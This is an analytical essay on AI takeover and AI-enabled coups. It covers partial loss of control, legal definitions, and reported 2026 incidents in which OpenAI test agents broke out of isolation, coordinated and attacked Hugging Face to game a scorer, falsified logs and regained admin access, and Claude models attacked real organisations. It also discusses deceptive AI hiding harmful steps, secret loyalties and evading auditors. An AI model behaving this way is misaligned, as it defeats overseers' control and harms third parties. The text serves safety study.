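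One proposal is to give AI systems the rights that companies already have to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then trade people a vaccine for computing time, and a court could step in if either side failed to deliver, because the stakes would be too small to threaten the court.

Their model shows why small contracts might prevent a large conflict. If both sides leave each other alone, each gets 3,000 points. If one side attacks while the other is peaceful, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does. But if they can also trade repeatedly, and each gains 3 points per exchange, then after 1,667 exchanges each has earned 5,001 points from trade, more than it could have gained by a surprise attack.

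The result depends on the trade lasting long enough. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. That is too optimistic if the relationship might end at any time. If each exchange has a chance q of being the last, the expected number of exchanges is 1/q, and trade is worth more than a surprise attack only if:

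3 ÷ q > 5,000

So q must be below 0.06 per cent. The points are only illustrative. If each exchange were worth 300 points instead of 3, q could be as high as 6 per cent. Still, an AI that expected people to become useless soon would have little reason to keep trading.

A known end date would be worse, because shortly before it the remaining trade would be worth less than an attack, and each side would want to strike first. Expecting this, each would want to strike earlier still, and this reasoning could undo the whole arrangement, much as it does among Bostrom's conspirators. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that cooperation emerges in their model only if the number of exchanges is not fixed in advance.

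Even an open-ended relationship might not be peaceful. If one side expects an attack, it does better to attack too, as in the trust dilemma between countries. Salib and Goldstein suggest that legal rights would also help with this, because granting them would signal that people intend to cooperate.

### Whether people would have anything to sell

All this assumes that people can still offer something of value to the AI. Salib and Goldstein argue that comparative advantage might let them do so even if AI became better at every kind of work. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need a full hour. Doing it herself would cost the lawyer $500 in lost earnings, but the accountant charges $300, so she hires the accountant.

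If computer chips were an AI's scarcest resource, it might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use all its chips for work it valued more. This could work because people don't need chips to live. They do need energy, so the arrangement would no longer work if electricity were the scarcest resource. Salib and Goldstein accept that the AI would then have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and leave people to starve.

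Comparative advantage also gives people only limited security. It makes some people worth hiring, but it doesn't make any of them hard to replace, and it gives them no way to resist if the AI sets wages by force. Their protection would have to come from what the AI would lose in a conflict. Salib and Goldstein mention a possible "dead hand" system that would automatically destroy resources the AI valued if the AI took over.

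They also agree that none of this would restrain an AI powerful enough to defeat humanity with little loss to itself. They expect legal rights to matter for moderately powerful systems, which could do enormous damage but could still lose a war or gain from trade. The argument therefore applies to the period before any AI has a decisive strategic advantage of its own.

Legal rights might also end that period, because an AI could use its earnings to buy computing power, weapons or political influence until it no longer needed to trade. Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, such as not improving itself without human oversight and disclosing how it uses its computing power. They think a fine or a loss of trading rights could deter an AI that had something to lose, while an AI that expected people to delete it anyway would have no reason to obey. But the duties would also work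 only if people could detect and punish breaches.

Their model has only two players, "humans" and "AIs", so it is of little use for analysing coalitions of humans and AIs against other people. An AI could honour every contract with a dictator while helping him conquer his neighbours. Trade would keep the peace between the AI and the dictator, but it wouldn't protect anyone else.

### How much control to give up

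Proposals for AI rights differ in how much control people would keep. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues for giving an AI inalienable ownership of its weights and of the computing power it needs to exist. The paper expects AI systems to stay loyal to such an arrangement partly because it would protect them from one another, which would give them a reason to cooperate even if they didn't need human labour. But people would give up the right to retrain the system or take away its computers, two of their best ways to punish a breach. The AI systems would then have to enforce the agreement among themselves, and they might agree to exclude people from it.

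*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) suggests that a stable legal status could encourage advanced AI systems to cooperate. It points out that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it, so recognising its rights might not conflict with safety measures.

*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) tries to combine legal rights with a fair procedure for deciding when people may restrict or shut down an AI. The hope is that a system would accept some risk of shutdown if it could expect fair treatment and a place in society. This arrangement would preserve the human veto for longer than transferring ownership would. The paper acknowledges that the arrangement would work only if people would pay for the procedure and AI systems would accept limits on their freedom, and that some of the technology required may be impossible.

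## Partial loss of control and the cases that fit neither argument

Control over an AI system consists of several abilities, and people can lose some of them while keeping others. A minister might be able to switch off the system that runs the tax office even though nobody on her staff can explain how it chooses whom to audit. In both the takeover and coup arguments, one party is firmly in charge, so they are hard to apply to such a case.

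### The abilities that make up control

Five abilities matter most for working out who would hold a decisive strategic advantage:

| Ability | What people can do if they have it | How they might lose it and keep others |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct** | Give the system a goal and have it pursue that goal | It ignores new instructions, though engineers could still retrain it |
| **Understand** | Tell what it is doing and why, well enough to predict what it will do next | It follows orders, but its plans are too complicated to check |
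| **Correct** | Change its goals or behaviour, for example by retraining it | The only people who knew how to retrain it have left |
| **Stop** | Switch it off or block an action | Copies still take instructions, but run in a country that refuses to disconnect them |
| **Replace** | Get the same work done without it | No other system or workforce can do the job |

People can lose some of their ability to direct a system even if it never disobeys. Uuk and colleagues describe four types of control distinguished by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which differ in how much the system interprets its orders. Suppose the minister tells an AI to shorten hospital waiting lists. Under explicit control, it follows the words literally, so it might delete names. Under implicit control, it uses common sense and treats more patients. Under intention-based control, it works out what she probably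 wants and treats the sickest first, even if this shortens the lists more slowly. Under delegated control, it acts without waiting for orders, and might close two hospitals because it predicts she would approve.

Yampolskiy considers purely literal obedience unsafe and full delegation a loss of control, so developers have to choose something in between. The more a system interprets its instructions, the less its behaviour depends on them.

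People can lose the five abilities in different orders. If a model copies itself onto rented servers, its developers may immediately be unable to stop or correct that copy, although they still have the original and understand the copy as well as before. A government that relies on an AI adviser might first lose its understanding of the adviser and then the ability to replace it, while continuing to give it orders.

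Different parties can also have different kinds of control over the same AI system. Anthropic couldn't alter or switch off Claude Gov once the Department of War had deployed it. The department could stop using the model but depended on Anthropic for a new version.

### How the EU and California word loss of control

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines loss of control as the danger that people will lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down" a model. This definition leaves out the ability to understand or replace the model. According to the Commission's overview, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing the code is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed all of it, and xAI has signed the safety chapter, which contains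 the definition.

The word "or" makes the definition ambiguous. Losing "the ability to read or write" usually means losing both, so the definition may require people to lose all three abilities. But signatories are also meant to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. This favours a broader reading in which losing any one ability is enough, and only that reading covers partial loss of control.

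California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. According to AGORA's database copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The model must also have done one of three things, one of which is "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". A committee analysis for the California State Assembly has the same wording.

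Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to evade their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. They usually have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The EU definition is about what people are able to do, so it can apply before any harm occurs. California's reporting rule mostly applies after someone has been hurt, with deception as the main exception. California also refers to a "developer or user", who may want different things. If a general uses a model in a way its developer has forbidden, the model may have evaded the developer's control while remaining under the general's, and it is unclear from the wording whether that counts.

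Neither definition fits a coup in which the AI obeys the coup's leader. The leader can still direct the model and shut it down, and the model isn't evading its user's control. California's category for crimes such as murder applies only to conduct without meaningful human oversight, and the leader would be providing that oversight. The EU code mentions concentration of power only as one of many examples for companies to consider when they draw up their own lists of risks. By contrast, every signatory whose models are advanced enough to fall under the safety chapter must assess loss of control.

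The International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control is narrower than the EU's. As quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers only cases in which AI systems "come to operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining ...". A case would not meet this definition if even one person, such as a dictator, could still shut the systems off.

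In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Apollo Research tries to reconcile the competing definitions. It draws 12 scenarios from 130 works and compares how much harm each would do and how hard each would be to interrupt. It then distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. Deviation does limited harm. People can contain bounded loss of control, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction. These degrees help in judging how urgent a case is, but not in determining who would be in charge.

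### A leader who follows plans he cannot assess

Suppose a president asks an AI system how to win a confrontation with a rival power. Its plan has 40 steps involving ports, satellites and loans to neighbouring countries, and he understands about ten of them. He approves it because the system's last three plans worked.

When a person follows an AI system's plan, it is unclear whose aims would prevail if the two disagreed, because he can object to a step only if he notices that it serves some other purpose. He can stop the plan at any time but doesn't know when he should. He could switch to another company's system, but he might not be able to tell whether its advice was any better. Whether he would win a later confrontation with the system depends on what has been built under the plan by then.

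The president has lost only the ability to understand the system, but this makes his other abilities much less useful. He holds whatever advantage the plan creates if the system is intent-aligned, but if it is misaligned, he may be giving that advantage away one step at a time. He has the same authority in either case, so he can't use it to determine which case he is in.

Checking part of the plan would help less than he might hope. If two of the 40 steps were harmful and experts examined ten at random, the chance that they looked at either harmful step would be only 44 per cent:

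1 − (30/40 × 29/39) ≈ 0.44

They might also fail to recognise the harm when they saw it. A deceptive system could hide it in the steps that are hardest to check, or combine steps that are harmless on their own. Another AI system could review the whole plan, but the president would have to know that the two systems weren't cooperating.

### An AI that obeys until it no longer needs him

Suppose the system has aims of its own and obeys the president because he is useful to it. He can sign treaties with other governments and order soldiers to guard its data centres. All his orders take effect, so his aims appear to prevail, but the system may be avoiding a disagreement until it is sure of winning.

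When an AI system takes orders from a person, which of them holds the advantage depends on whether he could still win a conflict with it. If his engineers could disconnect the system and somebody else could do its work, it obeys him because it has to, and he is in charge for now. But if the system has secured its own power supply and enough robots to maintain itself, he can neither stop nor replace it. The system then already holds the advantage, even if it still takes his orders. He might not notice the change, because obeying him could be the system's best policy both before and after he loses control.

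Apollo Research uses the term "state of vulnerability" for the dangerous period before such a system acts. During this period, a single event, such as a malfunction or misaligned behaviour emerging, could cause a serious loss of control. People might create this state by giving a system too much access, or the system might obtain the access itself. Loss of control is "suspended" if nothing has gone wrong yet.

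Apollo Research considers this suspension unstable, because every change in what a system can do, or where people use it, brings another chance of disaster. For example, if each change independently had a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one would pass 50 per cent after 35 changes (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 0.51). Real changes are unlikely to be independent or equally dangerous, but the risk of a disaster could still be high after years without one.

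### Why loyal and deceptive AI look the same

A takeover by a chief executive with a loyal AI would look "basically identical from the outside" to one by an AI that was using him and would later betray him, according to the AI Futures Project. Both systems have reasons to do the same things:

| What the AI does | Its reason if it is loyal | Its reason if it is deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly shapes the training of its successor | The successor will serve the ruler | The successor will serve the AI's own aims |
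| Deceives auditors | They might discover the ruler's plot | They might discover its own |
| Makes the ruler popular | He wants power | A popular ruler is a useful front |
| Warns him about his colleagues | They could stop him | They could stop the AI |

In the chief-executive scenario, the AI passes its secret loyalty to its successor by giving the successor the same goals. The misaligned AI in *AI 2027* does the same for its own benefit. Someone who discovered the tampering would know there was a plot, but not whether a person or the AI was behind it.

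This should worry the would-be ruler, because good service tells him almost nothing. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations only if one of them makes the evidence more likely:

odds of loyalty afterwards = odds of loyalty before × (chance of this behaviour if loyal ÷ chance of this behaviour if deceptive)

If the behaviour is equally likely either way, the fraction in brackets is 1 and the odds stay the same. A chief executive who began by thinking his AI was 70 per cent likely to be loyal should still think so after a year of perfect obedience. Suppose he values ruling the world at 100, keeping his job at 80 and being overthrown by the AI at 0. He should then attempt a takeover only if he is more than 80 per cent confident that the AI is loyal, and watching it obey can't raise his confidence above 70.

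Outside observers wouldn't know whether to stop the ruler or the AI. Arresting the ruler might end the takeover if the AI is loyal to him, but would only remove a figurehead if it isn't. A foreign government negotiating with him wouldn't know whose promises to rely on. But observers could sometimes act without knowing who was in control. For example, if they discovered that someone had disabled the monitoring of an AI's training, they would have good reason to halt the training.

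The two kinds of system differ in their goals, so a reliable way to inspect goals would tell them apart. Training records could also show that the executive had ordered the loyalty, although he might have done so on the advice of a deceptive AI. The AI Futures Project assumes in its scenario that checking an AI's goals is difficult. If that is wrong, the ruler and his auditors could find out whom the AI was serving.

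### How attempting a coup weakens control

Attempting a coup could damage each of the abilities the leader needs to control his AI. Davidson and Lukas Finnveden, one of his co-authors, both argued along these lines in the online discussion of their coup report.

A leader who trains an AI to hide its loyalty from everyone else is also teaching it how to hide things from him. To keep the plot secret, he may have to switch off logs and monitors that would have shown him what to correct. Human supervisors would also endanger him, since an engineer who could stop the AI might stop him as well.

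He might also lose the ability to replace the AI. A coup is easier if one company's systems run the armed forces and the government, but it is hard to do without those systems afterwards. By the time he wins, he might only be able to give orders, and he would have no way of knowing how long the AI would keep following them.

Some leaders would be better able to supervise the AI. An elected president with many supporters could have the army monitor its robots for ordinary security reasons, without revealing what he planned to do with them. A chief executive might have a few expert accomplices. But the more people a leader used to supervise the AI, the more could expose or obstruct the coup.

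Even so, Davidson and colleagues note in their report that a coup that relied on secretly misaligned AI "might well temporarily succeed".

### What a successful coup would show

Finnveden drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same weakness. If a coup would give a misaligned AI an easy opportunity to seize power, and the AI hands power to the coup's leader instead, that is evidence that the AI is aligned. He therefore thought the remaining risk of AI takeover would be much lower after a successful coup, and lower still if the leader ended the domestic race to develop AI and, with a large enough lead, the international race too.

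Another participant doubted that this evidence was strong. A misaligned AI that had used people to take over the United States might still need them to take over other countries. The coup would also show that the world had neglected security and alignment audits, which would make it more likely that the AI was misaligned.

A calculation shows how much depends on these two points. Suppose a loyal AI always hands power to the leader, L is the chance that it was loyal before the coup, and h is the chance that a disloyal AI would hand power over as well. The chance that it is loyal, given that it hands power over, is:

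L ÷ (L + (1 − L) × h)

| Chance it was loyal before the coup (L) | Chance a disloyal AI would hand power over (h) | Chance it is loyal after handing power over |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 91% |
| 50% | 90% | 53% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% |
| 20% | 90% | 22% |

The result is reassuring only if a disloyal AI would probably have acted on the opportunity instead of waiting. Such an AI has more reason to wait after a coup in one country, when it still faces foreign armies and rival AI systems, than after a takeover of the whole world.

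Finnveden replied that part of the disagreement was about definitions. Suppose the AI systems are almost guaranteed to end up in charge after a coup, but for a while they keep a human leader who believes he is in charge, because he is convenient for international politics. Is this a human takeover or an AI takeover?

Suppose that 100 coups succeed and AI systems later discard the leader in 60 of them. If those 60 count as AI takeovers from the start, the other 40 are human takeovers and AI is unlikely to take over after any of them, which fits Finnveden's original argument. If all 100 count as human takeovers, an AI takeover follows 60 per cent of them, and his argument fails.

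AI systems end up in charge in 60 cases, however people label the coups, so Finnveden thought the practical upshot was the same. The labels still matter when comparing estimates, because anyone who takes the number of human takeovers from one labeling scheme and the number of AI takeovers from the other will count 60 coups twice.

The four questions give a definite answer in Finnveden's example. The AI systems already hold the advantage if the leader can neither stop nor replace them and they would win any later conflict, whatever he believes about his position.

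### A shutdown that costs too much

A company might fully understand its AI system and have a working off switch, yet rarely be able to use it. Suppose the system runs card payments for most of Europe, and switching it off would cost the company $40 billion. If the company cares only about money, it should leave the system on unless doing so would cost more than that.

Suppose the system diverts $5 billion worth of computing power a year to a purpose of its own. If the managers consider each year separately, they will always tolerate it, because $5 billion is less than the $40 billion cost of shutting the system down. But over ten years they will lose $50 billion, so they would have done better to shut it down at the start. The system can do this openly as long as its demands stay small and the managers don't look far ahead.

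The company's aims would prevail in a serious dispute, but the system's would prevail in many smaller ones. If a second supplier's system could take over the payments and reduce the cost of a shutdown to $4 billion, the managers would have reason to act in the first year. Without a second supplier, the company's position weakens as more shops and banks come to depend on the system.

This is close to what Apollo Research means by bounded loss of control. It might also fall under the EU definition, because people may have lost the ability to "reliably" shut down a model if they would almost never dare to do it. But the system doesn't have a decisive strategic advantage. If it were about to take over the world, the company would have good reason to shut it down despite the $40 billion loss, provided the company realised what was happening in time.

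The company would pay for the shutdown, while other people might suffer most of the harm if the system stayed on. A government could therefore want to switch the system off long before the company did. If the government had the power to order this, the company's reluctance would matter much less.

### Institutions that hand over decisions

People could also lose control without anyone seeking power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) examines this possibility. As Chin and colleagues summarise the argument, AI could gradually change the economy, culture and states, and incentives could lead them to drift away from human preferences. In the end, people might be "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

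Suppose a bank lets an AI decide who gets a loan, because its competitors have cut their costs by doing so. The finance ministry then needs an AI to regulate the bank, since its officials can't keep up with the number of decisions. Journalists use AI to explain the new rules, and voters use it to decide whether they support them. Each choice is reasonable, but together they make it hard for a person who objects to the result to find anyone who can change it.

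According to Uuk and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases where people hand over important decisions to AI because of competition or trust in it, and the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems work around human oversight or oppose it.

Under the four questions, nobody holds a decisive advantage here, at least at first. If most citizens want cheaper housing but the systems that allocate land and credit direct them to more profitable uses, the citizens don't get what they want, even though nobody set out to defeat them. Any one bank could stop using AI but would lose customers to its competitors. All the banks could stop together, but only if someone could make them. Later, AI systems might run the police and the power stations too, and even a united public might be unable to reverse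 the change.

Handing over decisions isn't always a loss, though. Chin and colleagues argue that control is relative to who has it and at what level. A family might have no influence over how a bank assesses loans and still get the house it wants. If banks and ministries changed course soon after citizens changed their minds about housing, the citizens would still have control at the level they cared about.

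*Sense-making about extreme power concentration* is a set of notes by Rose Hadshar, the third author of the coup report. Commenters on the notes disagreed about whether institutions would keep responding to people who had become economically useless. One argued that democracy exists mainly because states need people to work and fight. Another gave Norway as a counterexample, since it grew rich from oil without becoming significantly more authoritarian, but conceded that this was a single case and that oil provides much less than 95 per cent of Norway's income. Norwegians also still do their country's work and serve in its army, so the example shows little about what would happen if machines did both.

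### A spectrum or a sharp line

Hadshar's notes include a two-by-two chart of ways that power could become concentrated. One axis shows whether people or AI systems end up with the power, and the other shows whether somebody seeks it or it emerges without a plan. The examples below illustrate the four combinations:

| | People end up with the power | AI systems end up with the power |
|---|---|---|
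| **Somebody seeks it** | Politicians spend ten years turning a democracy into a dictatorship | A misaligned AI overthrows its developers |
| **It emerges unplanned** | Automation makes a few company owners so rich that elections hardly constrain them | Banks, ministries and the media hand over their decisions |

Speed is separate from intent. The politicians' plot in Hadshar's example is slow but deliberate. An unplanned loss of power could take only a few months if companies released extremely persuasive AI before anyone had developed defences against it.

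Hadshar suggests treating both axes as spectrums. She expects most real cases to be mixed, and thinks "policing" the line between human and AI takeover usually won't help. The president who follows plans he can't assess supports her view, since he and his adviser each contribute something and neither is clearly in charge. Hadshar also doesn't think it is obvious that concentrated human power would be better than concentrated AI power.

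She gives another reason for looking at all these cases together, which she developed from an exchange with the researcher Nora Ammann. Some of today's checks on power are formal, such as elections and courts. Others depend on many people having money or weapons, or on people's ability to find out what is true. Weakening any one kind of check makes the others easier to weaken, whether the beneficiary is a person or a machine.

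But there is also a good case for a sharp line, because human and AI takeovers need partly different remedies. Davidson and colleagues stress how similar the two threats are, but they still distinguish an AI that seizes power for a small group from one that seizes it for itself. Requiring ten officials to approve every order would make a coup harder, but it would not stop a misaligned AI that ignored orders. A regulator who saw the two threats only as points on a spectrum might adopt this rule and believe it had reduced both risks.

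Laws also need thresholds, since a developer in California has to decide within 15 days whether it must report an incident. And an open conflict usually has a winner. For example, the president either can or can't disconnect his AI adviser when it resists.

It may be impossible to know in advance which is true. If the president has a 60 per cent chance of disconnecting the adviser, calling him the holder is a prediction that could easily be wrong. The spectrum is therefore better for describing how much influence each party has now, and the line for asking who would prevail if they fought. A leader who gives orders every day could be close to the human end of the spectrum even if he would already lose that fight.

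Hadshar qualifies her own chart by noting that AI takeover might not concentrate power at all. A misaligned takeover or gradual disempowerment could instead cause a power shift, in which many parties still share power but none of them is human. She has no firm view on how likely this is compared with power concentration.

Suppose that 10,000 AI systems with different goals ran the world's companies and ministries, and none had a decisive strategic advantage over the rest. Power might be spread as widely as it is today. A safeguard designed to stop any one party from getting too far ahead would have worked, but people would still have no say in what happened to them.

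## What tests and incidents show about who directs current systems

Nobody holds a decisive strategic advantage from AI today, so there are no examples to study. But models have already done things that nobody in charge of them wanted, which gives some evidence about who directs current systems. In each case, the model might have been serving its developer, a user, a hidden principal or a goal nobody intended. Who could have stopped it is a separate question, because a model can pursue the wrong goal and still be easy to switch off.

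The most detailed evidence comes from 2026 tests of hacking ability, in which a model has to break into a practice target. Testers usually turn off some of the safeguards in customers' versions to find out what the model could do without them. In three sets of tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic went on to target real people or organisations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. It gave the tasks to tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through many steps on their own. OpenAI meant to keep these agents off the internet and apart from one another.

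Some of the tasks were probably impossible by mistake. In its technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI says that no model has ever solved 198 of the tasks. Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. They got around their isolation, set up an improvised message board and reached the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

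The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the publicly available versions have.

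### What the agents wanted

At first, the agents seemed to be looking for the answers to their test, as Fortune (2026) reported in July. A Hugging Face employee told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report still describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions.

METR concluded that most of the agents sought Hugging Face's files to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks, but they expected the scorer to check the record of their work and fail them if they hadn't found the answer in the intended way. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed without the attack by submitting their answers.

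METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 per cent of the agents, and solutions or other attempts for about 30 per cent. METR didn't have time to check these classifications closely. Its disagreement with OpenAI has little bearing on whom the agents were serving, because on both accounts they wanted a passing score.

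OpenAI wanted to measure whether the agents could exploit a particular weakness, and according to their instructions, other approaches would fail. It did not want them to attack Hugging Face, and many of them recognised that doing so was outside their task. One reasoned that the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part, and concluded "We should continue." Neither account points to a person secretly directing the attack, so the agents are best described as pursuing an unintended goal.

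OpenAI had nevertheless helped to create that goal. Its review of earlier training found that models had sometimes earned rewards by cheating. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, got hold of the original and copied it. Such cheating increased over the training runs that led to the research model. The freight company's system in the earlier example learned to falsify arrival records for much the same reason.

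Carlsmith's conditions for a takeover attempt include caring about some outcome for long enough that a takeover would help, but most of these agents needed only to finish one task. Some, however, worked toward results they would never see. They took part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, or arranged for information about the scorer to reach the other agents after their own runs had ended. One agent with a large remaining budget raised the concern that it would give up its chance of passing, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." This doesn't show that the agents wanted power, but it does show that an agent's aims can extend beyond its own task. An OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents might have cooperated because OpenAI had trained them to work together in other settings, a possibility that METR's investigation did not cover.

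### Whether the agents acted as one party

The agents were more united than a crowd of strangers but less united than the "hive mind" in *AI 2027*. One agent became a coordinator and, by METR's estimate, sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents passed its work on, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received assignments that began with the coordinator.

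The agents also invented rules for asking one another to wait and for vetoing risky plans, and these rules sometimes worked. When one agent asked whether it could email a real researcher for access to a dataset, another objected that this would be manipulation, and the first agent dropped the idea. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a plan and went ahead when none did.

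A few agents had broader objections. One decided the activity was malicious and refused to join. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

METR also searched about 1,300 records of the agents' work for any attempt to warn people. It found between three and six agents that considered doing so, and none that tried. This is weak evidence against the idea that people could divide AI systems by rewarding one for exposing another, because nobody had offered these agents a reward and they had no obvious way to report what they saw. A company could fairly easily give its agents a way to report and see whether they use it.

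### How OpenAI found out and what it stopped

OpenAI had several chances to intervene before the attack. Agents in training had begun leaving messages for one another in May, and late that month an internal team noticed both the messages and some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The later events appear in OpenAI's technical report:

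| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Suspicious activity by agents taking ExploitGym | Staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded an internal service and given themselves administrator access to it | Took the service offline, withdrew the agents' access and fixed some weaknesses, then resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
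| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | Asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, and soon stopped the active ExploitGym tests |
| 20 July | The agents had credentials that Hugging Face had also found to be stolen | Told Hugging Face of the likely connection and blocked ExploitGym from running |
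| 23–25 July | The extent of the research model's role | Shut down work on its family of models, locked away the weights, and stopped all training and use of the model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Another version from the same family was still running | Shut it down |

The alert on 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems, and at first nobody knew it was related to Hugging Face. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack a week after it ended, partly because Hugging Face had announced it.

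### The four questions applied

During the attack, the agents' aims prevailed over OpenAI's, because they left the test it had meant to keep them in. But OpenAI didn't know about the conflict at the time. Once it understood what was happening, its own aims prevailed within days.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time because they ran on its computers. On 27 June, its staff considered ending the test but decided against it because they didn't realize they needed to. Hugging Face could also stop the attack on its own systems, and it cut off the agents' access on 13 July.

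OpenAI could easily replace the agents and could shut down the research model without closing the company, but the agents had no substitute for OpenAI's computers. On 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, and activity on the board fell sharply. METR couldn't determine why the runs ended. All the main coordinators METR had identified in the attack were gone by that morning.

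OpenAI won the only confrontation that took place, but that is weak evidence about who would have won a later one, because the agents weren't trying to survive or to keep people from stopping them. They often reasoned about how to get past automated checks, but only rarely about how to hide from people. A group that wanted to keep its power would have had a strong reason to hide from OpenAI first.

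A separate event on 19 July is more worrying in this respect. Agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Agents also took control of a cluster of computers in OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI had to rebuild the cluster and remove 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. It reports no effect on customers' data or its products. But the agents had gained powers over some of the infrastructure OpenAI relied on to contain them. If they had gained powers over enough of it, the answer to the second question would have changed.

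OpenAI had lost some of its ability to direct and understand the agents, but could still correct, stop and replace them. This was a partial loss of control, and nobody gained anything close to a decisive advantage.

### How far to trust the accounts of the attack

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the investigation, and OpenAI set the dates it would cover. The questions were about what the agents did and how they reasoned. They left out whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. These three omitted topics matter most for predicting who would control a more powerful system. The investigation also excluded the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

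METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from METR's report. METR says the report omits nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and couldn't question the research model. They had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records, although the same model had taken part in the attack. They found that the copies often accepted the agents' own view of what they were doing. In one case, a copy failed to make clear that an agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's software as harmless. METR saw no sign that the copies were lying but couldn't rule it out.

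The records were not entirely reliable either, because the agents had falsified entries in at least 96 of them, about 7 per cent. The falsifications were small experiments and easy to spot, and the agents were preparing to deceive the scorer, not METR. But an investigator of a more serious incident might depend on records that the suspects had altered and on an analyst that sympathised with them.

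### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations in six of these runs. The earliest incident was in April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July. When it published its findings on 30 July, it had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

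Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation without internet access. They were actually online because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company, not because they had escaped. Their task was to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into another machine, and nobody had told them where they could and couldn't look.

The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

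- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company in four runs. It eventually recognised each time that the company was real, and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** released malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be wrong, but then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation.
- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application, realised that it had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

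Anthropic says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On this account, the models were serving their developer, who had given them a task and false information about where they were. They resemble a system under what Yampolskiy calls explicit control, which follows an order literally but misses its purpose.

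This explanation fits the internal research model well, Mythos 5 reasonably well, and Opus 4.7 less well. Anthropic says in one passage that Opus 4.7 kept going because it assumed the real company was part of the challenge, but its more detailed description attributes this reasoning to only two of the four runs. In the other two, the model apparently knew the target was real and continued without making that assumption. Even then, it was trying to complete the task Anthropic had set.

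Anthropic, like OpenAI, was slow to notice the problem. It could stop its models as soon as it knew, and it halted all its cyber tests on the day it began the review. It points out that only the newest of the three models stopped by itself, which would fit a pattern of improvement, but it accepts that three separate incidents with different tasks can't establish one.

### The UK government's tests

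The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built none of the models it tested, had a similar experience. AISI tests models with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off, according to its *Incident Report*. From 25 to 28 July, its agents made 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. In 10 of these attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, an agent took action against real people or organisations without permission. Of the 19 such actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

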